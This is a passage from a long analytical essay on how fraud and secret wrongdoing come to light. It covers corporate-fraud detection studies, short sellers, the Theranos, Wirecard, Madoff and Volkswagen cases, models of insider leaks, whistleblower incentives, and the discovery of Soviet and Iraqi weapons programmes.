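Automated monitoring looks weak even so. According to CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud*, 49% of the organisations in the ACFE's survey used proactive data monitoring. If all the automated detections came from those organisations, monitoring gave the first alert in only about 6% of their frauds. But the frauds it caught had run for a median of seven months, compared with 12 months for those exposed by a tip.

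Organisations with data monitoring also had 53% lower losses and found frauds 44% sooner than those without it. They probably have more auditors and more careful managers too, so the software may explain only part of the difference. But its role in detection may also be undercounted, because an auditor who follows up a suspicious pattern in the data may report that internal audit found the fraud.

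The 3% figure is a poor guide to what AI can now do. The ACFE's category combines AI models with simple rules, such as one that flags two invoices with the same number. Many of the frauds also began in 2023 or 2024, when the available models were far weaker. Better software will still depend on the records it reads. In 39% of the cases the culprit created false paper documents, and in 28% false electronic ones. A model that reads every invoice could spot a clumsy forgery, but to catch a good one it may need a record from outside the company, such as the supplier's bank statement.

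### Frauds by large American companies

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, looked for every reported fraud at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 class actions, lawsuits that shareholders bring as a group. Law firms file these almost automatically after a sharp fall in a share price, so the sample was unlikely to miss a large fraud that became public, but many of the suits have no merit.

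Dyck and colleagues limited their sample to suits against US companies with at least $750 million in assets, which left 501. They removed suits that were dismissed or settled for less than $3 million, and some special types, such as those over how banks allocated shares in new listings. That left 230. They then dropped 14 in which the company couldn't have known the bad news when it made its optimistic statements. The final 216 are alleged frauds, because these suits settle before a verdict and the companies almost never admit wrongdoing. Some may have been gross negligence or mistakes.

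The researchers read about 800 news articles per case to identify who started the events that exposed the fraud. An assistant and at least one of the three researchers coded each case independently, and the researchers coded all of the cases again a year later. Their answer sometimes differed from the popular one. Sherron Watkins, an executive at the energy company Enron, became famous as the whistleblower in its 2001 collapse, but the researchers credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, where a reporter had questioned Enron's accounting the year before.

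In 64 of the 216 cases, the company's own managers or directors disclosed the problem, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. The table covers the remaining 152. The last column gives more weight to cases that led to larger fines and settlements.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases | Share weighted by penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% | 13.9% |
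| Stock analysts | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Media | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients or competitors | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Shareholders | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 3.3% | 2.3% |

In a 2007 draft, Dyck and colleagues credited employees with exposing 19% of the frauds they studied, industry regulators 16%, the media and auditors 14% each, and the SEC 6%. Employees and the SEC rank much the same in both versions.

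The SEC, the federal agency that polices the securities markets, found fewer of these frauds than journalists did. NBER's *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2007), a summary of the draft, suggests that an official searching from outside has difficulty finding fraud, while other people come across it in their ordinary work. A safety engineer, for example, may notice false maintenance records without ever looking at the accounts.

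The employees' share in the table may be too low and the journalists' share too high, because the researchers credited a journalist whenever the first article named no other source. An employee might have secretly tipped off the journalist in some of those cases.

The figure for short sellers depends on an inference from trading data. News reports identified them as the source in only five cases. But short sellers often prefer to stay hidden, so the researchers also credited them with any case in which bets against the company rose far above normal in the three months before the fraud emerged. This added 17 cases, ten of which had first been counted as disclosures by the company itself. Heavy betting is good evidence that some investors suspected trouble, but they may not have told anyone. Without the adjustment, the short sellers' share falls from 14.5% to 3.5%.

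Auditors exposed 6% of the frauds that ended before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002 and 24% of those that ended later. The act required a committee of independent directors, rather than the managers under audit, to hire and fire the auditor. The Enron scandal had also frightened the profession shortly before the act passed, and the later figure represents only nine cases. Still, the increase suggests that a routine check can find more when the people who carry it out have less reason to please the company.

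Tips matter much more in the ACFE's figures partly because the ACFE counts customers and suppliers together with employees. The rest of the gap probably has to do with who commits the fraud. Employers usually want to know when a clerk is stealing from them, and the ACFE found that people who reported outside a formal hotline most often told their direct supervisor. A supervisor may be the wrong person to tell when the chief executive is falsifying the accounts.

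### The frauds that nobody finds

Both counts include only frauds that somebody caught. Dyck, Morse and Zingales later used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how many frauds go undetected.

Andersen audited Enron and about a fifth of the other large listed companies in the United States. When the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, its clients had to find new auditors, who had every reason to go through the old accounts carefully. Journalists, investors and short sellers were also searching those companies for the next Enron. If Andersen's clients had been as honest as other companies on average, and if the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among them, the normal chance of detection would be

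share of other companies caught ÷ share of former Andersen clients caught

If investigators found fraud at 6% of the former Andersen clients and at 2% of other companies, the real rate would be 6% in both groups, and ordinary scrutiny would detect a third of the fraud.

The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies. They counted only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001, so companies could not have improved their behavior in anticipation of the scrutiny. They estimated that ordinary scrutiny catches 33% of frauds (95% confidence interval: 24% to 45%). In an average year, about 3.4% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came out, which implies that around 10% were committing one, whether or not it came out.

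The first assumption holds up fairly well. Before the scandal, Andersen's clients had no more restated accounts or fraud suits than similar companies, and from 2004 to 2006, once attention had moved on, the two groups were again similar. The second assumption is almost certainly too strong, because some frauds will have escaped the extra scrutiny. If so, the real chance of detection is below a third.

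The best estimate could also err in the other direction, because it relies partly on restatements, and a nervous new auditor might insist on restating accounts that an honest auditor could reasonably have approved. Using other measures of misconduct, the researchers got detection rates of up to 52%. Even at that rate, nearly half of the frauds would have stayed hidden, and nobody can tell whether those cases lacked a willing employee, a curious journalist or a competent auditor.

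### How short sellers profit from a fraud

Suppose a fund suspects that a company is inventing sales. It borrows 100,000 of the company's shares and sells them at $50 each for $5 million. It then publishes its evidence. If the price drops to $30, the fund buys 100,000 shares for $3 million, returns them to the lender and keeps $2 million, minus fees. If the price rises to $80 instead, the fund has to pay $8 million to replace the shares and loses $3 million. Its potential loss has no upper limit because the share price can keep rising.

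Activist short sellers' research methods include interviewing a company's former employees, according to Law360's *Activist Short Sellers Are The Dark Knights Of Wall Street*. Insiders who are never named therefore help expose some of the frauds that short sellers reveal.

*Looking Under the Hood of Activist Fraud Campaigns* (CLS Blue Sky Blog) models a short seller who has found a fraud and publishes only if the expected fall in the share price outweighs the costs and risks of the bet. Short sellers therefore have little reason to expose a small fraud, or one at a company whose shares are expensive to borrow.

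BSIC's *Activist Short Sellers* (2023), an article by a student investment club, cites a study of 159 fraud allegations by short sellers, 30% of which were confirmed. The other 70% were not necessarily false, since confirmation usually requires a regulator or court to take up the case and reach a conclusion. The 30% rate is also high compared with the 3.4% of large companies that were committing a detected fraud in an average year. But a fund manager who sells whenever a short seller alleges fraud will often be selling stock in an honest company.

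UNSW BusinessThink's *Responding to activist short seller attacks* is more positive about short sellers. It reports a consensus that their analysis is usually accurate because a false report would expose them to a lawsuit. Its examples are Gowex, a Spanish Wi-Fi company that collapsed after a report in 2014, and the forestry company Sino-Forest. The legal threat is probably weaker than this suggests. The research that the article describes, *Responding to activist short sellers*, found that companies responded to only 31% of reports and sued or threatened to sue over about 6%. Companies that launched an internal investigation after a report were more likely than others to face SEC enforcement or lose their stock exchange listing, which fits the idea that many of those reports had found real problems.

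Critics say short sellers can make money from a false report, because the price only has to stay down until they buy the shares back. The short seller Marc Cohodes has called the practice "smash and grab", according to Fortune (2025), although he also credited his competitor Hindenburg Research with exposing "some great frauds". Institutional Investor reports that a long federal investigation, which initially looked at dozens of people in the business, produced one indictment for securities fraud. The small number of indictments is weak evidence that the others were innocent, because it is hard to prove that someone published a claim knowing it was false.

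Price data are better evidence of whether short sellers mostly spread false stories. If they do, prices should tend to recover once investors have checked the claims. Ogorodniks and Sirbu (2020) examined 940 American campaigns from 2010 to 2017 and concluded that short sellers are on average informed investors who trade against overvalued shares. They also found a stronger immediate reaction when the short seller had a better reputation, so a record of false reports would make later campaigns less profitable. The average could still include a minority of manipulators, though, and an overvalued company isn't necessarily fraudulent.

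Activist short sellers were busy in 2025, although the practice had seemed to be in decline when Hindenburg closed that January. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Pause, Pivot, Pressure* (2026) counts 166 campaigns worldwide, over 55% more than in 2024. Vinson & Elkins' *When Short Sellers Attack* counts 151 against US companies alone, up from 122. Their definitions of a campaign must differ, because Diligent, which compiled the worldwide figure, puts the US share at just over 70%.

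### Theranos, Wirecard and Madoff

Theranos, a Californian company, claimed it could run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a fingertip. Investors valued it at about $9 billion in 2014. It was privately owned, so short sellers could not bet against its shares.

Theranos's own device could perform only a few of the company's tests, and not reliably. Regulators check laboratories' accuracy by requiring them to analyse standard samples and report the results. Theranos reported results from ordinary machines bought from other manufacturers, so the check did not test its own device. Tyler Shultz, a young employee whose grandfather sat on the board, complained to New York State's regulators about this in 2014. The following year a pathologist who wrote a blog passed a tip to John Carreyrou, a reporter at the Wall Street Journal. Carreyrou found the company's former laboratory director,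 then Shultz and other employees, and published his first article in October 2015. Another of his sources, Erika Cheung, had written to the federal regulator a few weeks earlier, and its inspectors found problems serious enough to endanger patients. In 2022 a jury convicted the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors, and a judge sentenced her to more than 11 years in prison.

Outsiders suspected fraud at the German payments company Wirecard years before an insider supplied documents. An Australian short seller pointed the Financial Times reporter Dan McCrum towards the company in 2014, and other short sellers published a long list of accusations in 2016. Wirecard denied everything and kept growing. In 2018 Pav Gill, a company lawyer in Singapore, investigated colleagues' claims that staff there were falsifying contracts and invoices. Gill lost his job, and McCrum based his articles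 from January 2019 on documents Gill had kept.

Germany's financial regulator responded by temporarily banning bets against Wirecard's shares and filing a criminal complaint against McCrum and a colleague. The fraud ended in June 2020, when Wirecard's auditor, EY, refused to approve the accounts because it could not confirm that €1.9 billion in cash existed. Two Philippine banks said that the documents showing the money were fake. The Financial Times reported that EY had for several years relied on papers from a trustee and from Wirecard, without asking the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the cash. A routine audit caught the fraud only after the newspaper's reporting had made it impossible for EY to accept the usual paperwork.

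The American fund manager Bernard Madoff fooled the SEC in a similar way. Harry Markopolos, a derivatives specialist in Boston, had no access to Madoff's firm. His employer wanted to offer clients a similar product, but Markopolos couldn't reproduce Madoff's results. Madoff claimed to buy shares in large companies and protect them with options, a kind of insurance against price falls. But he would have needed more options than existed on the exchange, and one fund that invested with him reported only seven losing months in fourteen and a half years. Markopolos concluded that Madoff was probably paying old investors with new investors' money.

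Harry Markopolos first sent his analysis of Bernard Madoff's returns to the SEC in 2000, and in 2005 he sent a longer version listing about 30 warning signs. The agency opened an investigation, and in 2006 Madoff gave its staff his account number at the clearing house that keeps records of who owns American shares. Madoff later told the SEC's inspector general that he had expected to be caught within days, since one enquiry would have shown that the shares weren't there, but nobody made that enquiry. The fraud ended in December 2008 because investors hit by the financial crisis wanted their money back. Madoff confessed to his sons, who reported him. His clients' statements then showed about $65 billion, nearly all of it fictitious.

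Regulators and auditors had checked the companies in these cases for years, but the checks failed largely because they used samples, documents or explanations that the company under suspicion had chosen. Volkswagen cheated on its official tests in much the same way, but an independent measurement exposed it.

### How a road test exposed Volkswagen

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, gases that irritate the lungs and help form smog. American regulators set strict limits on these gases and test cars in a laboratory, where the driven wheels turn on rollers while a technician follows a fixed pattern of speeds. From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that passed this test easily.

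The Volkswagen cars contained software that detected emissions tests from signals such as the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. A car on rollers can travel several miles without anyone turning the wheel, which almost never happens on a road. The software switched the pollution controls fully on during a test and turned them down on the road, which spared parts of the exhaust system and saved the company from fitting a better one. Volkswagen's engineers knew exactly what the tester would do, which put them in an even better position than a cyclist with an hour's warning of a drug test.

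Researchers uncovered the fraud by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, wanted to show European governments that diesel cars could be clean when the law was strict. It expected the American models to be clean, and paid a team at West Virginia University to measure their emissions in ordinary driving.

The team tested three diesel cars in California: a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. They put a portable analyser in the back of each car and connected it by a tube to the exhaust pipe. They drove through cities, on motorways and in the hills, and took the Passat to Seattle and back. The Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW mostly stayed close to or below the limit. Both Volkswagens passed when California's air regulator tested them on rollers in its laboratory.

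The results were more informative together than separately. A faulty analyser or an unusually steep route might have explained a high road reading on its own, but the BMW had carried the same kind of equipment over similar roads. A broken exhaust system was also an unlikely explanation, because the same Volkswagens met the limit in the laboratory.

The researchers published their findings in May 2014 and did not accuse anyone of cheating. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions in its explanation to regulators, and in December it recalled nearly 500,000 cars for a software update. California's engineers tested updated cars in the laboratory and on the road in 2015 and found that emissions had hardly improved. They then varied the laboratory procedure to see what changed the cars' behaviour. Regulators also said they would not approve the company's 2016 diesel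 models without a proper explanation.

In August 2015 a Volkswagen employee defied his superiors' instructions and told Californian officials that the cars treated their exhaust differently in the laboratory than on the road. The company formally admitted this on 3 September, and the US Environmental Protection Agency announced the violation two weeks later. Volkswagen eventually said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software that did this. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

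Technical monitoring gave the first alert in this case and ruled out one excuse after another until the company confessed. Without the employee, the regulators would probably still have exposed the fraud, since they already had the measurements and could keep the new models off the market. Testimony and internal documents mattered more for showing who had ordered the software and who had lied about it.

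The road test worked because it measured the cars in real use, and Volkswagen did not choose the cars, drivers or route and could not edit the analyser's records. The exhaust also had to leave through a tailpipe, which anyone who rented a car could reach. The study cost less than $100,000, far less than a police investigation of a company that size.

It came late, though, after Volkswagen had been selling the cars in America for about five years. Similar evidence from Europe had not led to enforcement. In 2011 the European Commission's research centre reported that diesel cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than in the laboratory. But the centre had not identified the software, European rules at the time set no limit for road driving, and national authorities were reluctant to confront their carmakers.

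Since September 2017 the European Union has required new car models to pass a road test as well as a laboratory one. Manufacturers know the permitted range of temperatures, speeds and hills, so they may be able to design for those conditions too. An unannounced test of a customer's car is harder to prepare for.

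## Why insiders speak or stay silent

Pav Gill kept the documents that helped to expose Wirecard, and a Volkswagen employee defied his superiors to talk to regulators. Many of their colleagues presumably knew something too and said nothing. How far anyone can rely on insiders depends on how often people who know of wrongdoing speak, and on what happens when they do.

### A model of exposure from within

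Suppose N people know a secret and each of them exposes it at a rate of λ a year. If they act independently and the rate stays constant, the chance that at least one of them exposes the secret within t years is

1 − e^(−λNt)

where e is about 2.718. Only the product of the three quantities matters, so 1,000 people over five years are as likely to expose the secret as 500 people over ten.

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) used a similar model to ask whether popular conspiracy theories, such as a faked moon landing, were plausible. It put λ at about four in a million. At that rate, 1,000 people have about a 2% chance of exposing their secret within five years. If λ is one in a thousand, the chance is over 99%. (The paper's formula counts at most one leak a year, which would lower the 99% to about 96%.) Whether insiders are almost useless as a safeguard or almost sufficient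 therefore depends heavily on λ.

### Where "four in a million" comes from

Grimes started with three secrets that people inside American institutions had exposed. Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study in 1972, in which the Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated. Frederic Whitehurst exposed unreliable forensic work at the FBI's laboratory in 1998. Edward Snowden revealed PRISM, an internet surveillance programme of the National Security Agency (NSA), in 2013. Grimes estimated how many people could have known each secret and how long it had lasted. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each secret came out.

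| Secret | People counted | Years | Estimated λ, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 |

For PRISM, the simple formula gives a 50% chance of exposure when λ × 30,000 × 6 is about 0.69, so λ is about 3.9 in a million. Grimes's version gives 4.09 in a million. He used this figure, the lowest, to be generous to the conspirators. Replacing it with the FBI figure raises the chance that 1,000 people expose a secret within five years from 2% to about 71%.

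Critics doubt nearly every number in the table. The 30,000 people counted for PRISM are the entire staff of the NSA. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, pointed out that the number who knew could have been in the hundreds or even the tens. If only 300 people knew, λ would be about 100 times higher, and our group of 1,000 would have about an 87% chance of exposure. Grimes acknowledged that he had probably counted far too many people, which he did deliberately to keep his estimate of λ low.

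The choice of cases, by contrast, pushes the estimate up. Hagen (2022) objects in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that Grimes looked only at secrets that came out. If nine other programmes as large as PRISM had stayed secret for the same six years, there would have been one exposure in ten times as many person-years, and λ would be about a tenth of Grimes's figure. Grimes thought his overcount of staff more than offset this bias, but nobody knows how many secrets are missing from the sample.

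Hagen also objects to Grimes's figure of 25 years for Tuskegee. Grimes counted from 1947, when doctors were withholding penicillin they knew would work, but the Public Health Service had been deceiving the men since 1932. Counting all 40 years lowers that estimate from 4.2 to about 2.6 in a million. The case is also unusual because the researchers published their results in medical journals.

Robbins also found a mathematical error. In Grimes's graphs, the chance that a secret had already come out fell as the conspirators died, which is impossible. Grimes (2016) fixed the equations in *Correction*, and the error doesn't affect calculations that assume a constant number of conspirators.

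A larger problem with the model is that λ isn't constant. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* describes the process as memoryless, meaning someone who has kept a secret for ten years is as likely to reveal it tomorrow as someone who learned it yesterday. But most of Armstrong's teammates kept quiet for about a decade, and then many talked to USADA within a few months, after something had changed what they stood to lose or gain by speaking.

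### Retaliation

For years, a rider who talked about Armstrong could expect him to retaliate. Filippo Simeoni, an Italian rider, had testified against Armstrong's doctor, Michele Ferrari. Simeoni said that during a stage of the 2004 Tour de France, Armstrong told him, "I can destroy you." Armstrong then mimed zipping his lips. USADA cites video footage in support of Simeoni's account.

Several other incidents in USADA's file involved people's jobs. After L'Équipe quoted Prentice Steffen, a doctor with another cycling team, in its coverage of the 1999 samples, Armstrong and his lawyers contacted Steffen's team. Its managers temporarily removed him because they feared repercussions. Armstrong also called Jonathan Vaughters's employer several times to suggest that it remove Vaughters from its management. Levi Leipheimer, a former teammate of Armstrong's, heard that his team's director refused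 to renew his contract because he had testified to the federal grand jury.

Families came under pressure too. After Leipheimer testified, Armstrong texted Leipheimer's wife "run don't walk". Betsy Andreu, whose husband had ridden with Armstrong, was one of the journalist David Walsh's sources, and Armstrong called her bitter and vindictive in the press.

Much of this evidence comes from witnesses who spoke despite the threats, and it appears in a file that a prosecuting agency wrote. Riders whom Armstrong frightened into silence would not appear in the file, so it can't show how much the threats lowered λ.

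Employees who expose corporate fraud report similar treatment. In the 2007 draft of a study by Dyck and colleagues, 82% of the employees identified by name alleged that they had lost their jobs, left under pressure or seen their duties change significantly as a result. The figure probably rests on no more than about two dozen cases. Employees who have already been fired also have less reason to stay anonymous, which would push the percentage up. In 45% of the cases that employees exposed, the employee stayed anonymous, perhaps because they expected the same treatment.

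The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave employees who report fraud some legal protection but no money. Employees exposed 20.7% of the frauds in the draft's sample before the act and 15.6% afterwards. Auditors were finding more frauds by then, so the employees' share could have fallen even if they spoke as often as before. Still, there is no sign that legal protection brought out many new informants.

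### Rewards

Money seems to have worked better. Under the US False Claims Act, someone who reports a fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep between 15% and 30% of the money it recovers. These suits are most useful in industries that the government pays, such as health care. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 46.7% of the frauds in health care and 16.3% of those in other industries.

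The reward may not explain the whole gap, because some frauds are easier for employees to detect. A hospital billing clerk can see that a treatment never took place, but few bank employees can tell whether the bank has valued its loans honestly. Still, the difference is large, and Dyck and colleagues concluded that employees who cannot bring such a suit seem to end up worse off by speaking.

Rewards could also attract people with weak or invented claims. The researchers checked for this by comparing the share of shareholder lawsuits in each industry that were dismissed or settled for less than $3 million. That share was lower in health care than elsewhere. This test is indirect because it counts shareholders' suits, not the informants' own.

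The False Claims Act could also be used in cycling, because the US Postal Service had sponsored Armstrong's team. Floyd Landis sued under it in 2010 and received about $1.1 million when Armstrong settled in 2018.

In 2010 Congress created a reward for reporting securities fraud. The SEC pays informants between 10% and 30% of the money it collects if their information leads to a successful case with penalties above $1 million. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2026 it received about 26,000 tips and awarded more than $158 million to 65 people, according to Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026). The average award, about $2.4 million, could make up for a lost career.

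Most people who send a tip will never receive such a sum. In fiscal 2025, the SEC made awards to 48 people and turned down 275, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). One informant saved SEC staff a great deal of time and qualified for an award, but received no money at the time of the decision because the agency had not collected any from the violator.

The SEC's yearly totals for whistleblower awards are a poor measure of how willing people are to speak. Bracewell's *Fewer Cases, Sharper Focus* (2026) puts them at about $600 million for 2023, $255 million for 2024 and $60 million for 2025. One or two large cases can dominate a year, and the SEC pays only after a case has ended, which may be long after the tip.

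### Legal pressure

Some insiders speak because the law leaves them little choice. Leipheimer testified to the grand jury because he received a subpoena, an order to give evidence, and lying to a grand jury is a crime. USADA could not issue subpoenas during its own investigation, and reported that some people close to Armstrong would not talk without one. Arbitrators could have ordered them to testify, but never did because Armstrong chose to forgo a hearing.

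An oath alone does not guarantee the truth. Armstrong denied doping under oath in the arbitration over his Tour bonuses. Vaughters, who had first-hand knowledge of doping on Armstrong's team from earlier years, signed a statement for the same arbitration that he had no personal knowledge of prohibited conduct by any team in the Tour, "including the Discovery Team in 2005". USADA called the statement "artfully worded".

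Lying is riskier when other people may tell the truth. Suppose a rider is considering lying to a grand jury, and each of his ten teammates has a 10% chance of testifying honestly. The chance that at least one of them contradicts him is 1 − (0.9)^10, or about 65%. If he comes to believe that each has a 50% chance, his estimate rises above 99.9%. This may be why so many of Armstrong's teammates talked at around the same time. Armstrong evidently wanted to keep them from talking. When Hincapie told him in July 2010 that federal investigators wanted to question him, Armstrong asked him to stay in Europe. The following month, Armstrong was trying to collect signed statements that there had been no "systematic" doping on the team.

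Investigators can also encourage insiders to talk by offering a lighter penalty. USADA gave the active riders who testified against Armstrong shorter bans, and it invited Armstrong to cooperate before it charged him. A shorter ban is easy for an agency to offer, but it gives a guilty witness a reason to say what the agency wants to hear, so it is safest when documents or other witnesses can confirm the story. The SEC also pays some guilty informants, but it can reduce their awards. In fiscal 2025 it reduced four because the informant had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it.

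### Witnesses whom testing had already caught

Landis, Tyler Hamilton, Yuliya Stepanova and Johannes Dürr had all been banned because of testing before they exposed others. An athlete who has already lost a contract and a clean reputation risks less by talking, and may resent others who doped and got away with it. Testing therefore helped produce some of the witnesses who later revealed doping that the tests had missed.

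Landis took almost four years to talk after testing positive, and Dürr took about five. Most banned athletes never expose anyone. Anti-doping authorities sanction well over a thousand people in a normal year, and only a handful have brought down a doping network. Many of the others presumably had little to reveal, because they doped alone or took a contaminated supplement.

Some of the most useful witnesses had not been banned before they spoke. Hincapie had never tested positive, and Vitaly Stepanov began writing to WADA in 2010, three years before his wife was banned. A ban also makes a witness easier to discredit, as happened to Landis.

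### Tips that come late, mislead or go nowhere

Insiders often speak late. In the 2007 draft, the frauds that employees exposed had run for a median of 20.9 months, compared with 9.1 months for those exposed by stock analysts and short sellers. The frauds that employees exposed may have been better hidden, but fear and loyalty probably delayed some employees. A reward can even encourage delay, because an informant paid a share of the penalty might gain by letting the fraud grow. In fiscal 2025, the SEC reduced eight awards because the informants had unreasonably delayed reporting.

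Useless tips take up time that investigators could spend on good ones. Two people sent about 12,000 of the 27,000 tips that the SEC received in fiscal 2025, after sending more than 14,000 the year before. The agency does not describe those tips as false, but its staff still had to deal with them. It also barred five people from the programme for repeatedly making frivolous award claims. In *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis, 2026), whistleblowers' lawyers report that AI is producing a surge of tips, some of which may lead to strong cases. The SEC's total did not rise in 2026, though a drop in tips from a few prolific senders could hide an increase in tips from other people.

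Deliberately false tips are rarer in the published record, perhaps because agencies discard them without comment. Defectors have misled governments about weapons programmes when those governments had few ways to check their claims.

A careful violator can also make sure that few people understand what they are working on. Hagen cites the philosopher M Dentith, who argues that many participants in a conspiracy may not know its aim, or even that they are part of one. Suppose 1,000 people work on a secret project but only 20 of them know enough to expose it. Even with λ at one in a thousand, the chance of exposure within five years is about 10%, compared with over 99% if all 1,000 knew enough. The true figure would probably lie in between, because people outside the inner circle can notice things. Whitehurst, for example, exposed forensic misconduct in the laboratory where he worked, although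 he had not taken part in it.

Even a well-informed insider can fail if nobody acts. The UCI dismissed Landis's email, WADA took no action on Stepanov's messages for years, and the SEC failed to follow up Harry Markopolos's warnings about Madoff. Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors at the FBI between 1992 and 1997. Buxtun tried several times to stop the Tuskegee study before the press took up his story. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, said the telephone company was giving the NSA access to huge amounts of data. His claim made the news but changed little. Hagen argues that Snowden succeeded where others had failed because he brought proof. The coach who sent USADA a syringe and Gill, who had documents, also succeeded because they brought proof.

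The model can allow for this. If q is the chance that a disclosure leads to action, the chance of exposure becomes

1 − e^(−qλNt)

With 1,000 people, five years and λ at one in a thousand, an authority that acts on every tip has a more than 99% chance of exposing the secret, while one that acts on a tenth of tips has about a 39% chance. Grimes counted only disclosures that succeeded, so his estimate of four in a million corresponds to q multiplied by λ in this formula. The rate at which people tried to speak must have been higher.

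### What an institution can change

An authority has the most control over q. It can assign staff to read tips, give them the power to investigate, and make sure they don't answer to anyone a tip might embarrass. It can also ask informants for something it can check, such as a document, a sample or an address.

Anonymous reporting can lower the risk of speaking. UK Anti-Doping began accepting anonymous reports by text message and WhatsApp in late 2024. It received 125 reports in the first half of 2026, 22% more than a year earlier, according to Sport Resolutions (2026). Reports contributed to three of the four sanctions it issued against athletes and led to 17 extra tests. The agency thinks the new channels helped increase reporting, though publicity could have had the same effect. But investigators may find it harder to ask anonymous sources follow-up questions, and a tribunal will usually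 want a witness it can name.

A sports body can offer reduced penalties, but large rewards, subpoenas and perjury charges generally require the backing of a state. Retaliation is harder to control. A court can compensate an employee after a company fires her, but no rule stopped Armstrong from phoning a witness's employer.

The violator decides how many people know the secret and how much each of them knows. An authority can still increase the number who know by making the violation harder to commit without helpers. The EPO test did this when it pushed Armstrong's team towards transfusions, which required more help.

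## How secret weapons programmes were discovered

Police exposed doping networks, but they are no help when their own government runs the secret weapons programme. Discovery then depends on intelligence services, satellites and other remote sensors, insiders who escape or contact foreigners, and inspectors, who have only the access that the government has agreed to or been forced to accept after losing a war.

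Defectors revealed the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme and helped to expose Iraq's work on nuclear weapons. Laboratory analysis of plutonium showed that North Korea had made a false declaration. People still dispute who first found Iran's main site. An Iraqi informant convinced the US government that Iraq had weapons laboratories that did not exist.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

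The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans developing and producing biological weapons but provides for no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 while secretly expanding its biological weapons programme. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, writes that Soviet leaders wanted to use genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses better suited to war. They kept the programme more secret than their nuclear weapons, because the treaty was about to make it illegal.

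The first alert came from an accident in 1979, when at least 64 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military biological facility. The United States asked for an explanation the next year, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Some Western scientists found this plausible, since people do catch anthrax from meat, and nobody outside the Soviet Union could check. In 1992 a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson was able to talk to victims' families and examine preserved tissue, and found that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the facility.

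Western governments gained a much better source in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain while abroad on business. He had directed one of the four main research institutes of Biopreparat, the civilian arm of the Soviet biological weapons programme, according to CISSM (2013). He described a network of laboratories disguised as a commercial organisation, with several thousand scientists and technicians, according to *Vladimir Pasechnik* (Wright 2001). The programme was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated, according to FAS. Pasechnik told The Spectator (1993) that he had worked on a plague strain that would resist antibiotics, and that he left out of "disgust" and a wish to help stop the programme.

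Britain and the United States confronted Soviet leaders in private. In January 1991 a joint team visited four Biopreparat sites, where staff had had time to prepare. The team saw no weapons, but it did see equipment that was hard to reconcile with vaccine research. The closest thing to proof came in April 1992, when the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had existed and banned further work. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, supplied many more details after he defected that autumn, too late to have prompted the admission.

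Pasechnik defected about 17 years after the programme's expansion and ten years after the Sverdlovsk deaths. No international body formally established the violation. Later Russian officials have gone back to claiming that the programme was purely defensive, and the military institutes remain closed to outsiders.

Even senior insiders knew only part of the Soviet biological weapons programme. Zilinskas notes that Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about top-level decisions, and that they learned what they knew of military plans mostly from military colleagues, sometimes in relaxed moments. When researchers later asked them how the Soviet Union meant to use the weapons, they could offer only educated guesses. Restricting information in this way also left fewer people able to expose the whole programme.

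An earlier, pre-treaty Soviet programme had come to light through the interrogation of prisoners. German forces captured several hundred thousand Soviet soldiers in 1941, and German intelligence officers questioned those who had worked at military facilities. Two of these officers handed over what they had learned when American forces captured them in 1945. Some of the information was wrong, but Zilinskas judges much of it worthwhile.

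### Iraq and Hussein Kamel

Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries promise never to make nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors count and measure the nuclear material a country declares, but before 1991 they had few ways to look for material or buildings it left out. Iraq passed these inspections while working to enrich uranium at undeclared sites. Enriching uranium means concentrating the isotope that sustains a nuclear explosion.

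After Iraq lost the Gulf War in early 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere in the country. Iraq still denied having an enrichment programme. An engineer who had defected then told American officials about machines that separated uranium isotopes with large magnets, a method other countries had abandoned as inefficient. In June, inspectors tried to enter a military base where they expected to find the equipment. Guards kept them out, but the inspectors photographed lorries carrying it away while soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the programme in July. In September, inspectors found bomb design documents in Baghdad, and Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a car park for four days because they refused to return the documents.

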